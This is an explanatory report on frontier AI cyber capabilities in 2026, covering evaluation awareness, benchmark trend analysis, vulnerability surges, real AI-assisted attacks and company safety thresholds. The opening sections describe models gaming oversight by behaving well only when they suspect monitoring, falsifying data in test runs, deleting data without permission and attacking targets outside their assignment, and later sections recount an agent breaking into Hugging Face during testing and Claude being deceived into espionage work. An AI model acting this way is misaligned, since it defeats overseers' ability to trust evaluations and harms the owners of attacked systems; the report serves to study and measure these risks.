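Oversight gaming is a narrower category in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. A model that reasons about whether there are hidden tests and then solves the problem properly is only metagaming. But if it follows a rule because the situation looks like a trap, that is oversight gaming, since it may break the rule when it doesn't expect to be monitored.

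A model can metagame without believing that it is being tested. OpenAI research from March 2026 includes cases in which a model obeyed an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, and the same reasoning could equally occur in ordinary use. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For the Astra card, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the chains of thought and flag metagaming and oversight gaming. This method finds only reasoning that the model writes down, and it cannot prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

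The card's clearest figures are for evaluation awareness, where a model's reasoning shows it knows or suspects it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work, with another AI model simulating the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

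Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in six artificial scenarios. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Transformer points out that the true rates may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models.

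This habit can develop without any training on safety tests. OpenAI studied o3 while it was being trained on capability tasks, before any safety training. During that time, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but the broader habit of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

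A model's awareness that it is being tested usually weakens safety results more than capability results, because it can give the model a reason to behave well but doesn't supply the proof or exploit needed to solve a task. However, a model that recognizes a capability test could deliberately underperform. OpenAI's card concludes that tests affected by metagaming can be treated much like contaminated ones.

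In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed high awareness of being tested.

OpenAI's replay of employees' work is more reassuring, because the tasks came from real use. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written that it might be in a test, Astra received 57% fewer. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, although awareness they did not write down still could.

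Training can make it hard to rule out that a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. In one test that gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about the test itself) fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misaligned behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing about the test.

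Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. The UK's AISI gave Astra hard, fully simulated cyber tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments.

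## Telling a step change from the existing trend

A step change is a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. Even a gain that involves no leaked answers or cheating can be ordinary progress, since a new frontier model should beat its predecessor. Recognizing a step change requires a fair way to compare gains on different tests and enough earlier results to fit a trend.

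### Percentage points and log-odds

A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first removes a fifth of a model's failures and the second removes ten out of every eleven. Measured in percentage points, progress therefore seems to slow as scores approach 100%, even if the model keeps improving at the same rate.

Odds avoid this problem. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds are p/(1 − p), the number of successes for each failure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* includes results in this form from the security company XBOW. Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for each one it missed, and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5. The equivalent percentages, 92% and 88%, look nearly equal, but Mythos Preview's odds are almost 50% higher.

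Taking the natural logarithm turns a ratio of odds into a difference:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Each doubling of the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 had 4.2 successes for each failure and Mythos Preview had 15.4, so the odds grew 3.7-fold and the log-odds rose by 1.30. The table applies the same calculation to other scores in Anthropic's April system card.

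| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.55% | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 | 0.68 |
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Olympiad proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 4.02 |

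The gain on SWE-bench Pro is nearly twice the gain on SWE-bench Verified in points, but slightly smaller in log-odds. The three-point gain on GPQA is about three-quarters as large in log-odds as the 17-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, although the GPQA gain could still be luck.

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is false if some tasks are faulty. If the highest attainable score is c, the better formula is ln(p/(c − p)). Suppose 4% of GPQA's official answers are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 96%. Mythos Preview's gain then rises from 0.50 to 1.21, because it closed more than two-thirds of the gap between Opus 4.6's score and 96%. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrected formula is undefined because Mythos Preview scored above the ceiling implied by the faulty tasks.

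Small score differences near the top of the scale also produce large changes in log-odds. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 on the olympiad by one mark out of 42, which adds 0.72 to the log-odds, more than the gain on GPQA. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the gain on ExploitBench is infinite, since OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. On ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, the gain is 0.53.

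The older model's score can change too. Opus 4.6 has a CyberGym score of 67% in Anthropic's card, but Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note on the public leaderboard. The higher score reduces Mythos Preview's gain from 0.88 to 0.54.

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Equal gains in log-odds on two tests can reflect different gains in ability. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a model from failing most of them to solving nearly all. The same improvement raises the score much less on a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty. The olympiad gain of 4.02 therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview improved eight times as much in mathematics as in science.

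Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. In its common form, the model's expected log-odds on the benchmark are

a × (C − D).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability rises by one unit, its score rises to 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, but only to 62% on one with a slope of 0.5. A computer searches for the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (a) that together best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If models X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, X and Z can be compared through Y.

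In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks in this way and fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its height above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain.

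Epoch allowed for faulty tasks by treating 95% as the maximum score on CyberGym and 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym. It based the ExploitGym figure on a private estimate by the benchmark's makers that 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited under the default settings. With that maximum, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits were 27% of the possible total, compared with 17.5% before the adjustment. Epoch got similar results with any ExploitGym maximum of 50% or more.

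The choice of benchmarks matters more, because most of the fifteen test how well a model builds exploits. Much of Mythos Preview's rise comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK institute's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code where scores still had room to rise. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but left open how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

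Anthropic had published its own index of general capability in April, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic drew one straight line through its best models up to a chosen date and another through those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date. The range is wide partly because only a few models determine each line. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

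Anthropic later estimated that the earlier trend was about 13.6 index points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April, was one point above the same trend line, within the margin of error. The jump was therefore specific to Mythos Preview and not shared by everything Anthropic was building at the time. Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by human researchers, not to help from AI, and gave the details only to outside reviewers. Such advances could raise one model's scores without changing the rate of progress afterwards.

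### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

*How good is Mythos?*, published in May, gave a much lower estimate than Epoch's. For each cyber benchmark with enough data, it fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the best scores from before Mythos Preview, then pooled the results. The median estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months, and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Mythos Preview's scores on CyberGym and on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test of writing rules to detect attacks, were almost exactly on the trend.

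Epoch's account of the dispute explains much of the gap between 0.75 months and 7 months. Some early tests, including Microsoft's and the UK institute's first round, used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. The earlier checkpoint completed 3 of 20 attempts on the UK institute's two ranges, and the stronger one completed 9 of 20. That difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real. The May analysis correctly reported that no model had completed the Cooling Tower range, but it covered a weaker model than the one partners were using.

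The other disagreement is over whether CyberGym is saturated, which matters because a test near its ceiling will make almost any new model look on trend. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as unsaturated and calls it the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch considers it nearly saturated. Frontier models can crash the target program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts, and the instructions do not make it very clear that only a crash from the described flaw counts. Epoch's view fits the later results better, because GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on CyberGym but fell far behind it on ExploitBench.

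A faulty test can also create a jump. On SWE-bench Verified, *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview ten months ahead of trend, its largest lead on any benchmark. Top scores had barely moved for almost a year, probably because of faulty tasks, so the trend line predicted almost no progress. On SWE-bench Pro, where scores had kept rising, the lead was about three months.

The case that Mythos Preview fits the existing trend is stronger for general capability. In the May analysis, it was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models on Anthropic's index. Compared with models from all companies on Epoch's general index, it was only about one month ahead (range: one month behind to 3.7 months ahead). Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding several other tests raised the estimate to two months. Part of Anthropic's jump was therefore catching up with other companies.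 In olympiad mathematics, for example, Opus 4.6 had been far behind GPT-5.4.

Even that lead of one or two months depends on which date counts as the release. The trend line uses the dates earlier models became generally available, but the analysis placed Mythos Preview at its announcement on 7 April. If the right date is 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale, the lead shrinks by two months. That would eliminate the general lead but still leave about five of Epoch's seven months in cyber.

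GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The jump may therefore have been small for a buyer with a fixed budget. On ExploitBench, though, extra time would probably not have closed the gap between the two models.

### Time horizons and doubling times

An index has arbitrary units, which makes it hard to say what a gain means in practice. Time horizons use human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the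 model's success rate P from the human time t. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

ln(P/(1 − P)) = b × ln(h/t).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%. For 80% success the log-odds must be 1.39, so the tasks have to be shorter. If h is eight hours and b is 0.8, the 80% horizon is only 1.4 hours. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon could therefore show a large jump even if the models were equally capable.

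A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Those times come from people new to the task, who usually need longer than someone who already knows the project. The model succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but not necessarily on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

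If horizons grow at a constant percentage rate, they double at regular intervals. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024 and an 80% success rate. Over a year, the horizon would multiply by 2.8 at the earlier rate and by 5.9 at the revised one. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on a single release. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

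It is much harder to say by how much. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate begins to fall requires failures, and there were almost none on these long tasks. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could reliably solve only 61% of all possible tasks of that length would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of solving all six.

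AISI's token limit also makes it possible to calculate a time horizon, because models succeeded too often without it. The human task times are uncertain as well, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The results support AISI's finding that recent models were ahead of the old trend, but they cannot establish the doubling time of a new one.

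METR has the same problem with software. In January METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated in a progress report. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The software trend did not break as visibly as the cyber one. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. This small difference is weak evidence against a jump, because one model near the top of the suite's range can barely move a trend.

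The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were even less certain. METR's strict figure of 11.3 hours has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours and the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. That is a sensible way to judge risk when a test fails, but it can't show that Sol was on trend, because METR partly assumed that it was.

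*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a narrower skill, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. It puts Astra's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of Astra's range exceeds their 2028 figure, so this looks like a step change, although Astra nearly saturated the tasks. These horizons cannot be compared with METR's, because METR lets models reason in writing.

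### What a regulator could tell on release day

On 7 April a regulator could see from Anthropic's system card that Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6 in software and cyber tasks, by more than chance could explain. The model had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic tried, in each of ten attempts, so the usual security puzzles could no longer measure its ability. Outside testers had found that an early version could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. That finding alone could be grounds for restricting access, whether or not the model was ahead of a trend.

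Some of the card's evidence was also narrower than it looked. In a new test, Anthropic gave models crashes from Firefox and asked them to build exploits, with several of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 over 250 trials, but nearly all its successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

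The regulator could not yet tell how far ahead of other companies the model was. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later. The harder exploit benchmarks and AISI's results for the stronger checkpoint followed in May. METR's estimate also came in May, because a time-horizon test alone takes at least one to two weeks. Epoch published its seven-month figure on 11 June, two days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale.

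It took longer still to learn whether April was an exception or the start of faster progress. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Mythos 5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, whereas a seven-month lead would have lasted until November if the old trend had continued. This suggests that the frontier was moving faster than the old trend, though one range near its ceiling is not conclusive evidence. In September, Mythos 5.1 was on the trend of the Mythos models in Anthropic's general index, which also makes a one-off jump less likely.

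Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were also catching up. In May Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were an average of four months behind closed models in general capability. On cyber tasks, AISI found in July that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

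## From test scores to real software and real attacks

A jump in scores matters for oversight only if it affects software people use. The best evidence so far comes from defenders, who got the strongest models before almost anyone else in 2026 and publish many of the flaws they fix. Attackers hide their methods, so much less is publicly known about what they have gained.

### The surge in published vulnerabilities

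Software makers list confirmed flaws in a public register, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Most entries carry a severity score out of 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as high or critical. Epoch AI tracks the entries of 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. In June it reported that the number of high and critical entries from these organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

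In a later count, Epoch AI found that such entries from the 21 organizations kept rising, to about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490. Epoch had first put that record at about 440. The counts change because organizations amend entries after publication, so the April and May percentages are approximate too.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also gives monthly figures for every organization that reports to the register. The table shows the high and critical entries combined.

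| Month | High and critical entries | Multiple of the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 monthly average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 3.3 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 5.2 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 4.9 |

In May, all organizations together published twice the 2025 average, while the 21 notable ones published 3.6 times their baseline. Several of the 21, including Microsoft, had early access to Mythos Preview. The increase is consistent with the model having helped but doesn't prove it, because those companies also have large security budgets.

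The share of entries rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to half in October 2026, so an increase in trivial reports cannot explain the surge. But some of that shift may come from better evidence rather than worse flaws. A bug that looks minor gets a higher score once somebody shows how to exploit it, and the new models are good at showing how.

The register also lags behind discovery. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had helped identify more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, not all of them public. That is more than all the organizations in the register together published from March through May. Some of the 10,000 will turn out to be less serious than they first looked, but many of the flaws added to the register after May had probably already been found by then and were waiting for a fix.

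### Firefox and Linux

Two models have searched Firefox for vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 early in 2026. In April, Mozilla, Firefox's developer, said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. The searches also differed in effort, so the 12-to-1 ratio overstates what the newer model alone contributed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

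The bigger change was in exploits. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found into working exploits in only two cases, and only with the browser's sandbox and some other protections removed. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, so defenders could search for flaws cheaply while attackers still had to pay for exploits.

That advantage had shrunk by November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, checks that they are real, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run it validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per flaw, including unsuccessful searches.

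Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, which reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same harness. OpenAI also reported 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. OpenAI supplied all of these counts, but the severity ratings came from Mozilla, which began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports.

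The 81 Firefox flaws came seven months after Mozilla had fixed 271 others. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but one thorough search by a frontier model evidently left serious flaws that the next model could find.

The Linux result also shows how loosely a benchmark score tracks results on real software. The ExploitGym score rose 1.6-fold, from 30.3% for Sol (OpenAI's September figure) to 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, while the number of Linux exploits rose 5.7-fold.

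One reason may be that the Linux agents had to succeed at several steps in a row. If a job has three steps and a model completes each 40% of the time, it finishes 6.4% of jobs. At 70% per step, it finishes 34%, more than five times as many. A modest gain on a test of one skill can therefore come with a much larger gain in finished exploits. There may be other causes. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less security work, and spending on the two models may have differed even though they shared a harness.

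Individually, these exploits are also less dangerous than the total suggests. An attacker needs an account on the machine to use any of them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reported that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. But according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models also helped build exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library used by Node.js and other software. That flaw let an attacker run code remotely. An attacker who combined a flaw like that with one of the 948 could take complete control of a server without first having an account on it.

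### Better models or more searching?

The number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look and on their tools. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Daybreak added more. Sceptics can reasonably say that this much money would have produced a spike in discoveries even with 2025 models.

Vulnerability reports had begun to rise before Mythos Preview was public. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, as saying that reports on its site quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting more than doubled, so each person filed up to twice as many reports on average, and no one accounted for more than about 3% of the total. Neither increase required a model that only Anthropic and a few partners could use.

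AISLE, a startup that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, offered a more direct challenge when it reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased in April. However, AISLE gave the models the relevant pieces of code, and recognizing a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. The result still shows that a model need not be at the frontier to understand such flaws. Somebody could run a cheap model over every function in a project if they could handle the false alarms.

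The result from curl, a data-transfer program on billions of devices, supports the sceptics better. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This well-checked program gained little from the jump, either because those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find or because curl had few serious flaws left.

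Few programs get as much attention as curl, and companies with large private codebases reported more vulnerabilities. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used frontier models to find seven times its usual monthly number of vulnerabilities across its products. That result came from several models, including OpenAI's. The internet company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on 50 of its own code repositories and judged it to be more than a refinement of earlier models. Both companies were Anthropic's partners or customers.

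The best reply to the spending argument is that a stronger model can reduce the work of checking results. If a share q of a tool's reports are real and each report takes t hours to check, people spend t/q hours checking for every real flaw. If each report takes two hours and one in ten is real, that comes to 20 hours. If half are real, it falls to four. If each report also comes with a working exploit that the checker can run, t might fall to half an hour and the total to one hour. Buying more searches from a weaker model does not reduce the checking time per real flaw, and it leaves people with more reports to check.

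Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers noted how few false alarms there were, although four out of five reports at curl were false alarms, so the rate can still be high on a hard target. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could link several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first.

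More searching therefore explains some of the surge, and possibly most of its early part, but it explains the rise in exploits much less well. Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox flaws in only two cases despite repeated attempts, and Sol produced 166 Linux exploits with the same harness that GPT-6 Cyber used to produce 948. If cheap models can already find flaws, keeping the best model away from attackers does little to stop them searching, but it may still slow them in exploiting what they find.

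### What attackers have done with AI

Criminals and states were using frontier models in real attacks before the jump of April 2026. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent scanned for weak systems, collected passwords, helped choose which files to steal and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. The criminal chose the crime and directed the agent, which let one person do work that would once have needed a team.

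In an espionage campaign the following month, the attackers left more of the work to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. The operators picked the targets, built the software around the model and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including mapping networks, writing exploit code and sorting the stolen data. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

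Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other defenders check its account.

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or small group with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks, according to Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The AI helped plan the attacks and write the tools. The attacker got in through exposed login pages with weak passwords, and moved on when a target had better protection. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls.

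The benchmarks whose scores jumped in 2026 are a poor match for these cases. All three attackers used models weaker than Mythos Preview, and AI mainly gave them speed and the ability to handle many targets at once. A company could have stopped the firewall attack with better passwords, however well the attacker's model scored on ExploitBench.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that attackers had also started using AI to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws, and that this had shortened the time between disclosure and attack. It added that the work still takes substantial human expertise. This report is weaker evidence than a documented case, because an exploit usually carries no sign of whether AI wrote it.

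The closest thing to a real attack at the new level of skill was an accident during testing. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, chaining at least three zero-days across the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI. The systems were real, and nobody had planted the flaws or guaranteed a way in.

The public record probably misses many attacks. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its service, but nobody monitors an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. The most careful attackers are also the least likely to appear in a company's report. The three cases therefore show some of what attackers have done with AI, but not how often.

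### The race between patch and exploit

Publishing a fix alerts attackers as well as users, because the code change points to the flaw. An attacker then has to build only one exploit, while every owner of the software has to install the update.

Owners are slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were known to be using, which should be the first that anyone fixes. After 30 days, 85% were still open in the organizations it studied, and it took about 55 days to fix half of them. For the attackers' side, *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's security firm Mandiant, estimated the average time from a patch to the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Together they give a rough timeline:

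| Days after the fix | What happens | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The maintainers publish the fix | Nearly all |
| 5 | Average first attack in 2023 | More than 85% |
| 30 | Many owners are only starting to update | 85% |
| 55 | Half the flaws are closed | 50% |
| 63 | Average first attack in 2018–19 | Just under half |
| 365 | A year has passed | About 8% |

When an exploit arrived on day 63, about half of users had already updated, but by 2023 the average exploit arrived when hardly any had. AI cannot be the main reason for that change, because no model in 2023 could build exploits like these.

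It also means that AI can add little danger through speed alone. Cutting five days to one would add four days of exposure to a wait of about two months. The larger danger is that attackers will exploit more of the flaws that defenders publish. They have ignored most published flaws, partly because a good exploit takes weeks of a skilled person's time. At around $1,280 per exploit, including discovery, many more flaws become worth exploiting. If organizations publish five times as many serious flaws as in 2025 and attackers can afford exploits for a larger share of them, the number of updates that are dangerous to delay could grow much more than fivefold.

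That price comes from OpenAI's own run, with a model that criminals cannot buy. But open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in July, so a similar price is likely to become available to criminals.

Writing the fix can also take months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in the autumn to deal with two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. Calif, a security company, had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, another security company, independently found both. If two teams of defenders can find the same flaw within weeks, an attacker with a similar model can too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users only briefly.

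PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Cloudflare and others prepared protections that could go live before the flaws became public. These protections can block attacks on sites whose owners have not yet updated. But a coalition of companies needed two months to arrange them for one project, and the Linux run alone turned up 948 flaws. InternetUA reports that OpenAI had sent Linux's developers 304 critical findings, along with suggested fixes.

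When OpenAI started the programme behind the PHP effort in June, it acknowledged that maintainers were already facing more reports with the same limited time. AI can also write patches, and OpenAI's system produced one for each of the 948 Linux flaws, but someone still has to check that each patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The Hacker News cites research in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed to fix a flaw completely. An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one because it shows attackers where to look and leaves the flaw open.

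### How far the evidence reaches

Good evidence links higher scores to results on real software. The models that did best on exploit benchmarks also built more exploits for Firefox and Linux, and the maintainers of both have been fixing the flaws. Attackers have also used AI in documented real attacks, although they relied mostly on weak passwords and ordinary tools.

Nobody has yet shown that the jump in exploit skill led to more successful attacks. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicted attacks of unprecedented speed and scale, some of them fully autonomous. OpenAI sells tools to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast. But the reasoning is sound, because exploits are getting cheaper, organizations install fixes slowly, and the same skills reach weaker models within months.

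Sceptics point to the lack of a catastrophe since GPT-5.5 went on general sale in April, but this is weak evidence about the stronger models. GPT-5.5 completed no ExploitBench exploits in the main test, and the models that did far better have been released to the public only with safeguards, or not at all. A clearer test would be to count how many newly patched flaws attackers exploit each month, and how soon, before and after models as skilled as those become freely available. If defenders have used their head start well, that count might rise without an increase in successful break-ins.

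## How a cyber result triggers a company's safety threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy that names dangerous abilities in advance and links them to safeguards, so they can restrict a model before successful attacks increase. The company tests for those abilities, and its own staff judge whether the model has them. If it does, the company must add protections and, in some cases, delay a launch or stop development. Writing the rules early lets a company decide what a dangerous model would require before it has a finished product and a launch date.

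### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed cyber rules of the three. It addresses risks of "severe harm", which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for cyber skill, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardening a system means strengthening it against attack, for example by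 isolating programs from each other. OpenAI does not define how much hardening is enough.

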